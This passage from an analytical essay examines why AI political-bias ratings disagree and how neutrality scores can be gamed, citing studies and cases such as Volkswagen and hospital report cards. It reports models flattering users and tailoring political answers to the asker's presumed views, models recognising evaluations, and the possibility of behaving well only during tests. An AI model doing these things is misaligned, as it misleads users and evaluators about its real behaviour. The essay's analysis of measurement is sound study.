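The Swedish results nearly reverse this ranking, with OpenAI first and xAI last. Vetto's results put Grok, Claude and GPT in the same order as the Post's ranking by left-only answers, but move Gemini from first to last. Vetto and the Post tested the same versions of all four models, so a change of model is unlikely to explain the difference. More likely, Gemini presents both sides when asked a question but yields when a user keeps arguing. One of Vetto's simulated users, a nurse, insisted that the economy had been better under Biden than under Trump. Gemini first said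 that there was no universally accepted answer, but by its twelfth turn it was telling the nurse "You are absolutely right." It acknowledged opposing views in 93% of its answers to the Post, but met Vetto's criterion for doing so only 12% of the time.

### How can one company's models score 89% and 17%?

The scores differ even more than the rankings. GPT-5 was even-handed on 89% of Anthropic's pairs, while GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 17% of its answers to the Post. The change of version may explain some of this gap, but both figures could be right about a single model. When the Post asked about the electoral college, OpenAI's model endorsed abolishing it. The same model might still write equally good essays for and against abolition if two users asked for them. It would then pass Anthropic's test because it helps both sides equally, but fail the Post's because it endorses one side when nobody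 has asked it to argue for that side.

OpenAI's own estimate looks even more favourable, with fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showing signs of political bias. However, most ChatGPT conversations are not about politics. If one response in a thousand were political (an invented figure), 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

### Does Grok lean left or right?

In NewsBench, Grok's failures leaned right four times as often as left, and on questions about elections 76% of them leaned right. The Post, however, found that Grok gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones.

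The Post and Forum AI may not have tested the same version of Grok. The Decoder reports that the Post tested Grok 4.3, while Forum AI's announcement specifies GPT-5.5 but gives no version for Grok. Forum AI collected its NewsBench results over several months before publishing them in May, and the copy of Grok 4.3 in the Swedish study is dated 30 April 2026, so at least some of NewsBench's answers probably came from an older Grok.

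The contradiction is also smaller than it seems, because the Post's result rests on 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones. In 22 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least that uneven would occur about five times in six. The Post's data therefore give almost no evidence about which side Grok favours overall, though they are good evidence that it is often one-sided.

The direction of Grok's lean may also depend on the topic. The Decoder notes that Grok's answer on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's public position. In the Swedish study, Grok was more conservative than the other models on migration, crime and gender. For instance, it scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03. A rater that asks many questions about immigration and few about taxing the rich might therefore place Grok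 on the right, while a rater with the opposite mix might place it on the left.

### Scope: what counts as bias

Much of the disagreement arises because the raters assess different things, as ESG raters do. Anthropic's main score doesn't penalise a one-sided essay, but the Post's rule would fail it. The Post's categories don't capture a model that mentions both sides and then always recommends the same one. Vetto penalises flattery and echoing the user's outrage, which can't build up in a test that stops after one answer.

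NewsBench's best-known figure can mislead because it covers more than neutrality. Bloomberg reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but someone who remembers only the number may think 90% were politically slanted. The models also ranked very differently on accuracy and neutrality. ChatGPT had by far the fewest answers with factual errors (9%, against 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok), yet its neutrality failures were the most lopsided.

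Raters also disagree about which positions belong to the left or the right. On the Post's question about military conquest, an answer that gave only arguments against conquest counted as left-leaning, though most Republicans would agree with it. What counts as left or right also depends on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues found the models near the middle of Swedish politics, and contrast this with an earlier American study using a similar method, in which all the models leaned towards the Democrats. The same answer supporting generous public healthcare could look partisan in the United States and unremarkable in Sweden.

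### Measurement: how the rater gets an answer

The clearest evidence about measurement comes from *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that reran the Post's test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then removed the unusual conditions one at a time. The Post's system instructions limited answers to 30 words and told the models to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person and not "give the essay a title".

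| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Also without the other instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row changes the scope by keeping only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. The earlier drops come from measurement alone. None of the deleted instructions mentions politics. The author suspects that the word "essay" prompted the models to argue for one side, but the experiments on single sentences were too small to settle this.

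Some of the lean remained when the author had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers by a stricter standard, under which an answer could contain both sides and still favour one. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 73% of its answers, and Claude in 30%. The same GPT-5.5 answers can therefore be reported as 16% one-sided or 73% slanted, depending on the standard. The author thinks the Post exaggerated a real but moderate lean, which seems a fair reading of both figures.

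Anthropic also gave system instructions to only some of the models it compared. Claude had the instructions it receives on Anthropic's website, which tell it to be even-handed. Grok and Llama had their developers' instructions, but GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. Claude's instructions could account for some of its lead over GPT-5, though Gemini reached 97% without any.

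Ratings also differ in whether they cover web search. OpenAI left it out of its test because search relies on separate systems for finding and choosing sources. NewsBench grades the sources that chatbots cite. When asked about liberals' views of gun regulation, for example, Claude and Grok both cited an online ammunition shop. A model that gives balanced answers without search could pick up a slant from a page like that, and OpenAI's test would miss it.

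(The identity of the person asking and the language of the question can change the answer too, which is a large enough subject for the next section.)

### Weight: how much each failure counts

Differences in weight accounted for only about 6% of the disagreement among ESG raters. They may matter more for AI models, as the Post's own figures suggest. Let $L$ be the percentage of left-only answers and $R$ the percentage of right-only ones. A rater could score bias as

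$$B=L+wR$$

where $w$ is the weight on right-only answers. If $w=0$, only left-leaning bias counts and Grok scores 40, just ahead of Claude on 43. If $w=1$, both kinds are equally bad and Grok scores 73, far behind Claude, which is still on 43. If $w=-1$, a right-only answer cancels out a left-only one. Grok then scores 7 and ties with Gemini for first place, although it gave both sides in only 27% of its answers. Mediaite described Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced models, which is true only if opposite biases cancel out.

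Weights affect neutrality ratings more than ESG ratings because a model can do very well on one criterion and badly on another, whereas ESG raters tended to give a company similar marks on all criteria. In Vetto's test, all five models scored between 85% and 96% on giving competing policies similar coverage, but between 3% and 59% on declining to take sides. A rater who scored only coverage would put Claude Opus 4.8 narrowly first, while one who scored only declining to take sides would put Grok 40 points ahead of it.

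Berg and colleagues calculated what percentage of the disagreement among ESG ratings came from each cause. Nobody can do the same for the neutrality tests, because they have too few models and categories in common.

### Do the graders agree?

The available checks suggest that the choice of questions and instructions contributes more to the disagreement than the AI graders do, though the graders also matter. Most of the raters rely on AI graders, which may have political leanings of their own.

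Anthropic had other models regrade the answers to 250 of its prompts. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with it 94% of the time. Human graders doing a similar task agreed with one another only 85% of the time.

Agreement of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs pass. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of pairs, choosing them at random. They will both pass 81% and both fail 1%, and so agree on 82% without having read a word. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the graders cover:

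$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}\approx\frac{0.92-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx0.56$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The 90% is an assumption, but the result is close to the kappa of 0.55 that Anthropic reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Kappa was 0.76 for the two Claude models. Anthropic considers the comparison with human graders more informative than either value, because kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every pair passes.

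The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, differed most over Llama 4. In an appendix to its test, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for example because it only said that the issue was complex. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which one side got a noticeably better argument. Claude marked both kinds of pair as failures. The graders had the same written instructions but apparently weighted parts of them differently. Claude's reading seems closer to what Anthropic means by even-handedness, but another rater could reasonably be more lenient.

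Vetto's results suggest that changing the grader affects scores more than rankings. Its strictest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave Grok 62%, and its most generous, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave it 80%, but all four judges ranked the five models in the same order. Simple labels leave less room for disagreement. When the LessWrong author had GPT-5.6 Sol relabel the Post's answers, 178 of the 180 labels matched the newspaper's. Deleting a few sentences of instructions caused a fall from 80% to 34%, which two changed labels can't explain.

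Some of the graders still need checking against people. Bruinsma and colleagues set aside 540 texts for two human coders, who had not finished when the study appeared. Forum AI's judges agreed with its experts 86% of the time, but a judge that passed every answer would be right about 75% of the time if about a quarter of answers deserve to fail on neutrality.

### The developers' replies to the Post

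Schaul prints the three companies' responses to the test. OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more room for context.

OpenAI's statement is the hardest to accept as it stands. The Post published its code and instructions, and *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* used them to test GPT-5.5 and got similar results. The statement, as the Post reports it, doesn't specify what settings OpenAI used. If OpenAI asked the questions without the Post's instructions, it would have seen far fewer one-sided answers, but it would have been running a different test.

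Gemini's 7% needs less explanation because it is only two answers out of 30. Models vary their answers, so both could easily come out balanced if the test were repeated.

Anthropic's objection is the best supported. In the rerun, Claude gave left-only answers 38% of the time with the Post's instructions and only 9% without them, so the Post's figures are a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. The figures are still useful for comparing models, because the 30-word limit made balance harder and some models were much better than others at giving both sides within it. Gemini did so 93% of the time.

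Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who ran the user panel, had a similar exchange with OpenAI in 2025. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, they replied that they were measuring how users perceive a model's default slant, whatever the company intended. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but the panel's conditions were not really the default, because the models were given the same system instructions the Post used, including the one about the essay, except that longer answers were allowed.

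## Does a model answer differently because of who seems to be testing it?

Most neutrality raters ask their questions anonymously, but a model can use hints about who is asking to adapt its answer to that person's presumed views. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. It is largely a by-product of training on human evaluators' scores, because evaluators tend to give higher scores to answers they agree with.

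Pollsters have long known that people answer differently depending on who seems to be interviewing them, a problem called *interviewer effects*. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether models do the same when raters question them about politics.

### Asking as a Democrat and as a Republican

The researchers used the Political Compass Test's 62 agree-or-disagree statements, 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. The last set came from surveys, so the researchers knew how real Democrats and Republicans had answered it. In April 2026, they tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

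In the first round, the prompts said nothing about who was asking. All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires, and their answers to the Pew surveys were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57–63% of questions. The second round repeated the two shorter questionnaires and the 500 most partisan survey questions under six conditions, which brought the total to 30,990 responses. One condition began each question with the words "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". Another presented the asker as a progressive Democrat.

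| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across the six models) |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Not specified | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | within 5 points of "not specified" |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The Republican label cut the Democratic share by between 28 and 62 points, depending on the model. It also moved five of the six models to the right of centre on the Political Compass Test, while GPT-4o stayed on the left. The Democratic label had much less effect; by the researchers' main measure, the models moved about eight times as far toward the Republican as toward the Democrat.

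### Why the Republican label had more effect

Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the imbalance to a ceiling effect, in which a model that already gives mostly Democratic answers has little room to move further left but plenty to move right.

The figures fit this explanation well. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the Democratic label raised the share from 73.5% to 89%, which is 58% of the distance to 100%. The Republican label lowered it from 73.5% to 28.5%, which is 61% of the distance to zero. Relative to how far the share could move in each direction, the two labels had about the same effect, so the imbalance is not evidence that models adjust their answers more for conservatives.

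The eight-to-one ratio is also partly due to how the researchers measured movement. For each party, they calculated the average number of steps on the answer scale between the model's answer and the answers of the party's supporters. In an invented question about stricter gun laws, for example, 50% of Democrats strongly favour them, 30% favour them, 15% oppose them and 5% strongly oppose them. Among Republicans, the figures are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

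| Model's answer | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly favour | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Favour | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Oppose | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| Strongly oppose | 2.25 | 1.00 |

Suppose the model's default answer is "favour". Moving one step left for a Democratic asker brings it no closer to Democrats, because many of them hold the milder view, while an equal step right for a Republican asker brings it 0.40 closer to Republicans. In the real data, the average leftward movement was so small (0.010, against 0.081 to the right) that the exact ratio means little, but the imbalance was in the same direction in all six models.

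The researchers also see the ceiling as a sign that models adapt to their audience rather than hold a fixed ideology. In their data, the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right for the Republican (a correlation of 0.80). This evidence is weaker, because with only six models, unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that strong about one time in 18. The models could also be near the ceiling because of a lean that has nothing to do with the asker.

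Another possibility is that the models treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes. But a smaller version of the same imbalance appeared when askers introduced themselves as researchers at the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress, and neither introduction sounds like a request to play a part.

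### What models assume about an anonymous asker

The default lean could be sycophancy if the models assume an anonymous asker is liberal. To test this, the researchers asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. With no information about the asker, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican one 11% of the time. They chose the Democratic answer 87% of the time for a declared progressive and 19% of the time for a declared conservative. In a separate check, 94% of the models' descriptions of the anonymous asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

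Other results in the study count against the explanation that the models' answers lean left because they are tailored to a left-leaning academic. When the models rated the anonymous asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, just below the midpoint. The models may have treated the answer they would have given anyway as the one a neutral person would want. The researchers also introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing civics homework, and each description changed the answers less than a tenth as much as the Republican label did.

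Törnberg and Schimmel concede that the default lean is real and that they have not shown it would disappear under a truly neutral prompt. They make a much stronger case against treating the lean as a fixed property of the model, since a rating based on anonymous questions would badly mispredict what these models told a declared conservative.

### Conversations instead of questionnaires

People rarely state their party and then ask for a multiple-choice answer. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 longer conversations with six newer models. Scripted users revealed their views on a topic over several messages, asked a direct question about it and then pressed twice for an answer. Two AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 meant always illegal and 10 meant always legal.

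In this setting, five of the six models declined to give a view on abortion at least 76% of the time, counting answers that described both sides and endorsed neither. GPT-5.5 declined only 7% of the time, and its answers varied with the user's politics, averaging 8.4 for strong liberals, 4.8 for strong conservatives and 6.8 when the user had revealed nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a view to strong conservatives 35% of the time, but to any other group 5% of the time or less. A test that examined only the content of Claude's answers would miss this difference in how often each group received a view.

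Timoneda agrees with Törnberg and Schimmel that the asker matters but does not find the same imbalance. GPT-5.5's answers moved 1.6 points for strong liberals and 2.0 for strong conservatives. While users were still explaining their views, most of the models went along with liberals more readily than with conservatives. Only Grok 4.3 adapted its answers on abortion to conservatives alone. The different formats probably explain much of the conflict between the studies, since a model that must choose a letter can't present both sides. Timoneda also tested newer models, and on only one issue, abortion.

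Models adapt to users on some subjects but not others. All six adapted their answers on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but condemned Nazism even to a sympathiser. On climate change, four gave sceptics and believers almost identical answers, but Grok's agreement with the scientific consensus fell from 9.6 out of 10 for an anonymous user to 6.8 for a strong sceptic.

A user can reveal a political identity without stating an opinion, or the reverse. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by asking 13 models to comment on 450 invented news events. Each prompt included a description of the user's political type, an opinion about the event, both, or neither. AI judges scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

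Every model shifted toward the views it associated with the user's political type, but the models that shifted most tended to respond least to stated opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). Kimi K2.5's replies to right-wing and left-wing types were 15.8 points apart, but it moved 5.2 points away from stated opinions. Llama 3.3 70B showed gaps of 4.6 points for type and 10.3 for opinion. A rater who tested sycophancy only with stated opinions would therefore think Kimi unusually independent. A rater also can't simply add the two effects, because the shift from both together was well below their sum.

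On a scale that left room to move in both directions, the largest shifts Fu and colleagues found were about 9 points to the right and 8 to the left, so they too found nothing close to an eight-to-one imbalance.

Pressure during a conversation can also make a model commit more firmly to a position. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-plays, such as a dispute over forming a union, with mounting pressure to choose. Commitment to a position averaged 3.1 out of 5 after a direct question and 4.5 during the role-plays. The models' overall lean changed little from stage to stage.

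### The language of the question

The language of a question is another clue about who is asking. Timoneda cites research in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian, but only 19% when asked in English.

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, compared 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination, they had the model write ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral. They trained a simple classifier to tell the first two groups apart, then used it to place the neutral passages between them. This shows whether a model's "neutral" writing is closer to its writing in favour or its writing against, without anyone having to define left and right.

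Differences involving language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and differences between models for 12%. The effect of a language depended on the topic, and no language consistently favored one side, so a rater can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to every score in Thai or Greek.

However, only 12% of the total variation was systematic. The other 88% arose among prompts on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model, mostly because of their wording. Language explained about 7% of all the variation, and the choice of model explained between 1% and 2%. Some of the language effect may come from translation, because the researchers translated each phrase only once. Swapping near-synonyms within a language moved the neutral passages by 0.16 on the study's scale, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model.

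*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found similar instability on the Political Compass Test. Across eight open models and 14 languages, scores depended heavily on the language, the wording of the instructions and the format of the answers.

### Do models recognise tests?

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test, whoever is running it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three developers of closed models did better than its predecessors.

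These models were asked directly whether they were seeing a test. They seem to raise the subject much less often unprompted. In experiments with hints about users' preferences, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models treated the exchange as a test in under 5% of their written reasoning. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, but questionnaires can be obvious enough that a model comments on them. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a model playing a sceptical character remarked on the "lightning round" of ethical scenarios and asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework".

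Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most a small effect on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue a safety assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

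The closest evidence on political opinion comes from surveys of personality and social bias. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that models described themselves more flatteringly when they were told, or could infer, that they were being evaluated. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, reduced such answers in nine models by making the models choose between equally flattering statements. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) also found social desirability effects when models judged people rather than themselves, especially where gender or race was involved.

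None of these studies shows that recognising a test changes how a model treats political viewpoints. The closest attempt is a condition in which Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as a university researcher auditing AI, and the answers barely changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because the models already tended to identify the anonymous asker as a researcher, so the introduction may have given them no new information.

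### One score or several

A score from one anonymous prompt in English describes one kind of conversation. For the models in the first study above, a rater could instead publish three figures: the share of Democratic answers for an anonymous user, for a declared progressive and for a declared conservative. Better still would be a profile that covered ordinary users who reveal their views gradually, and that recorded who gets an answer at all. (Varying the asker may also make a test harder to game.)

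Similar averages can hide large differences in how two models answer particular groups. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 on abortion and found averages of 5.1 and 4.7, counting refusals as 5. Both versions sided with conservatives, but they treated liberals differently. When Grok 3 gave strong liberals a view, it averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's views for liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7.

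Whether adapting to the user is a fault depends on the definition of neutrality. Fisher and colleagues' approximations of neutrality include both treating every user alike and mirroring each user's leaning. A profile shows which of the two a model does, so it is useful to readers who favor either one.

All of these effects can occur without the developer intending them. Training on human approval can produce sycophancy that nobody planned, and Timoneda could not tell from outside whether xAI meant to change how Grok treats liberals. If a model behaves better in a test than with its users, that therefore doesn't prove its developer tuned it to the test, although a developer could do so.

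## How can a score rise without any gain in neutrality?

A developer that wants a better neutrality score can make its model more neutral, or it can make the model better at the test. A simple formula separates the two:

$$S=Q+T+N$$

Here $S$ is the score and $Q$ is the model's true quality, meaning how even-handed it is with its users. $T$ is the gain from the developer's work that helps only on the test, and $N$ is noise, such as luck in how the rater worded the questions.

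Suppose a developer has four weeks to improve a score of 70. Each week of work on real quality adds 1 point. Test-specific work, such as training the model to use phrases that the grader rewards, adds 5 points in the first week, 3 in the second, and less than 1 point a week after that. If the developer cares only about the score, it will spend two weeks on test-specific work and two on quality. Its score will rise to 80, but only 2 of the 10 new points will reflect better quality.

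The developer puts its effort where points take the least work to gain. It might still choose to improve quality for other reasons, such as complaints from users. If it valued a point of quality as much as five extra points of score, a week of real work would be worth 6 points to it, and even the easiest trick would be a worse use of its time. Rewarding the score therefore makes gaming more tempting but not inevitable.

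Gaming does the most damage to a ranking when some developers do it more than others:

| Developer | True quality | Test-specific gain | Score (ignoring noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 72 | 12 | 84 |

B ranks first although A has the better model. If both had gained 12 points from test-specific work, both scores would be too high, but A would correctly rank first.

Across many developers, the share of the variation in scores that reflects quality is

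$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(N)}$$

as long as the three parts are unrelated. Say that quality has a standard deviation of 4 points and noise one of 2. Before anyone games the test, quality explains 16/(16 + 4), or 80%, of the variation. If developers then game it to different degrees, so that $T$ has a standard deviation of 6, the share falls to 16/(16 + 36 + 4), or 29%.

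Raters can reduce noise by asking more questions. In the 16-language study by Amayuelas and colleagues, 88% of the variation arose among prompts on the same topic, and that figure hardly changed when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' choice of words. Repeating one question therefore helps little, but averaging over 100 differently worded prompts would cut the noise from about seven times the systematic variation to about 7% of it. Averaging does not remove test-specific gains that recur on every question.

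### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure can lose its connection to a goal. The mildest, *regressional* Goodhart, affects every imperfect measure and requires no gaming. Someone who picks the top-scoring model picks partly for quality and partly for luck. In the example above, if noise is the only source of error, a model that scores 10 points above average is typically about 8 points better than average. Once developers game the test, a model with the same score is only about 3 points better.

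In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between a score and the quality it is meant to measure holds for ordinary scores but breaks down for extreme ones. OpenAI's test may have this problem. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity do not get a perfect bias score of zero. A model trained until it scored lower than these references would look more objective than they do, but its answers might well be worse.

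*Causal* Goodhart comes from acting on the measure directly. People who weigh counterarguments tend to write "however", so counting the word is a fair way to find balanced essays as long as nobody tries to raise the count. If someone adds "however" to one-sided essays, the count rises but the essays are no more balanced.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this mistake *causal* when the people who set the goal make it themselves, and *adversarial* when someone with different goals exploits the measure. Their adversarial example is a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. A developer that trains its model to satisfy a newspaper's test resembles the cobra breeders. A developer that trains on its own test can make the causal mistake without meaning to deceive anyone, because it may mislead only its own staff.

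Optimising a flawed measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how the gaps between the measure and the goal are distributed. Harm is more likely when very large gaps are relatively common. A neutrality test would have large gaps if, for instance, it gave top marks to some kinds of useless answer.

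### Stopping at the pass mark

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Energy Star label for energy-efficient products. To earn it, a refrigerator must use a set percentage less electricity than the legal maximum. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) examined the full-size refrigerators on sale in the United States between 2003 and 2010. One cluster just met the legal standard, another just met the Energy Star requirement, and few models did much better. The requirement rose from 10% below the legal maximum to 15% in 2004 and 20% in 2008. Each time, manufacturers introduced models that met the new requirement and discontinued those that had lost the label.

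Manufacturers had little reason to exceed the Energy Star requirement. Houde estimates that the label raised prices by 1% to 6%, but a refrigerator that easily beats the requirement carries the same label as one that barely meets it. The EnergyGuide label estimates each model's running costs, but some buyers ignore it and look only for the Energy Star label.

A refrigerator that just meets the requirement does save electricity, so this is not quite gaming. But a pass-or-fail label gives manufacturers no credit for exceeding the requirement. The requirement also varies with a refrigerator's size, the position of its freezer and whether it has an ice maker, so a certified refrigerator doesn't necessarily use less electricity than an uncertified one of a different design.

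Neutrality tests have pass marks too. In Anthropic's test, the pass mark is a grader's probability of 0.5 that two answers are similarly helpful, so raising that probability from 0.55 to 0.95 does not improve the developer's score. Under the Washington Post's rule, an answer that gives the second side a paragraph scores no higher than one that gives it a clause. It is plausible that developers will do just enough to pass, but there is no published evidence of it. Anyone could look for evidence in Anthropic's test, because the prompts and grading instructions are public.

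### Behaving well only during the test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and weakened them in normal driving, when some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

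The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly but wrongly assumed that the cars would behave the same way on the road. More precise measurements or repeated tests would not have helped.

An AI developer might not need to write such software, because models can often recognise tests by themselves, as the previous section explained. A dishonest developer could also have its chatbot check each question against a published test and return prepared answers to any that match. There is no documented case of either affecting a neutrality score.

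The tested product can also differ from the one in use without any deception. Anthropic tested Claude with the system instructions from its own website, but companies that build products on Claude can write different ones and don't have to follow Anthropic's standards on politics. The published score therefore describes the Claude that people use on the website. Unlike Volkswagen, Anthropic disclosed the test conditions, and the website's users do get those instructions. But a reader who applies the score to another company's Claude-based chatbot would make the same mistake as the emissions laboratories.

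### Supplying the right paperwork

Raters that rely on companies' own accounts are easier to fool. Energy Star used to accept whatever energy figures manufacturers submitted for most products. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, invented four companies and 20 products to test the programme. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that Energy Star certified 15 of the products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and a computer monitor that was approved within 30 minutes. Real companies contacted two of the invented ones to buy their products.

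The programme required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. For two of those, it also chose the firm that would do the checking, and the safeguard worked. For another, the investigators got round the requirement by certifying that the product met a safety standard for ozone.

The investigation showed that cheating was easy, but not how often real manufacturers cheated. Officials said they also relied on tests of products already on sale, and GAO did not examine how well those tests worked. It did note earlier findings that some manufacturers might be using computer controls to manipulate energy tests, a method that would be more like Volkswagen's than like the alarm clock submission.

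The US government's Care Compare website helps people choose a nursing home, but its figures for serious falls come from the homes themselves. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined falls that had put residents in hospital with a major injury. It found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report these falls, and concluded that the low rates probably reflected missing reports rather than safer homes.

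A Brookings article on nursing homes in California found a similar problem with a broader set of ratings. Homes with more to gain financially reported better results, but these did not match what inspectors found on site that year or the next. The inspectors' ratings did predict patients' complaints. The article estimates that only 6–12% of the homes inflated their ratings. Evidently, a minority of cheats can make a rating unreliable, because readers can't tell which homes are cheating.

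Most neutrality raters question the models directly, so false paperwork is less of a danger. It matters more when readers rely on a developer's test of its own product. For example, outsiders can't check OpenAI's estimate of how rarely ChatGPT's responses are biased, because it comes from users' private conversations. There is no evidence that OpenAI or any other developer has falsified a neutrality score. (A developer can also mislead people by choosing which true results to publish, which the next section covers.)

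### Neglecting what the test leaves out

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both sets of figures that November. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see things about a patient that a database doesn't record, which gave them a way to improve their figures without operating any better.

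Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 2% risk of dying and 20 who look no different in the database but have a 12% risk. On average, 4 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away the 20 riskier patients, the death rate falls from 4% to 2%, but nobody is any safer, and the patients turned away may be worse off.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this happened. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes elsewhere, using records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. It followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack as well as those who had bypass surgery, because hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who arrives with a heart attack.

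Among bypass patients, deaths within a year of surgery fell by about one percentage point in states with report cards, compared with other states. This made the report cards look successful, but the bypass patients had also become healthier, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the year before.

Among all the heart attack patients, the results were much worse. Bypass operations became more common, but only for patients who had not been in hospital during the previous year. The sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, another way to restore blood flow to the heart. They also returned to hospital with heart failure more often (up about 2 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%) and had more repeat heart attacks (up about half a point, on a base of 5.5%). Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other. Hospital spending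 rose for healthier and sicker patients alike.

Earlier researchers had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements. Dranove and colleagues got a similar result when they used the earlier method, which counted only people who had surgery. This makes it more likely that selection of patients explains the difference between the two methods' results. In a survey they cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, although other surveys suggested that report cards had little effect on decisions.

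The study covers only the first few years, and the researchers note that the long-term effects could be better, for example if weak surgeons leave the field or improve their skills. They also found that teaching hospitals treated a larger share of the most severely ill heart attack patients, which suggests that patients were ending up in more suitable hospitals. Still, this is the most worrying of the older cases, because the measured outcome improved while the outcome that mattered got worse for the people most at risk.

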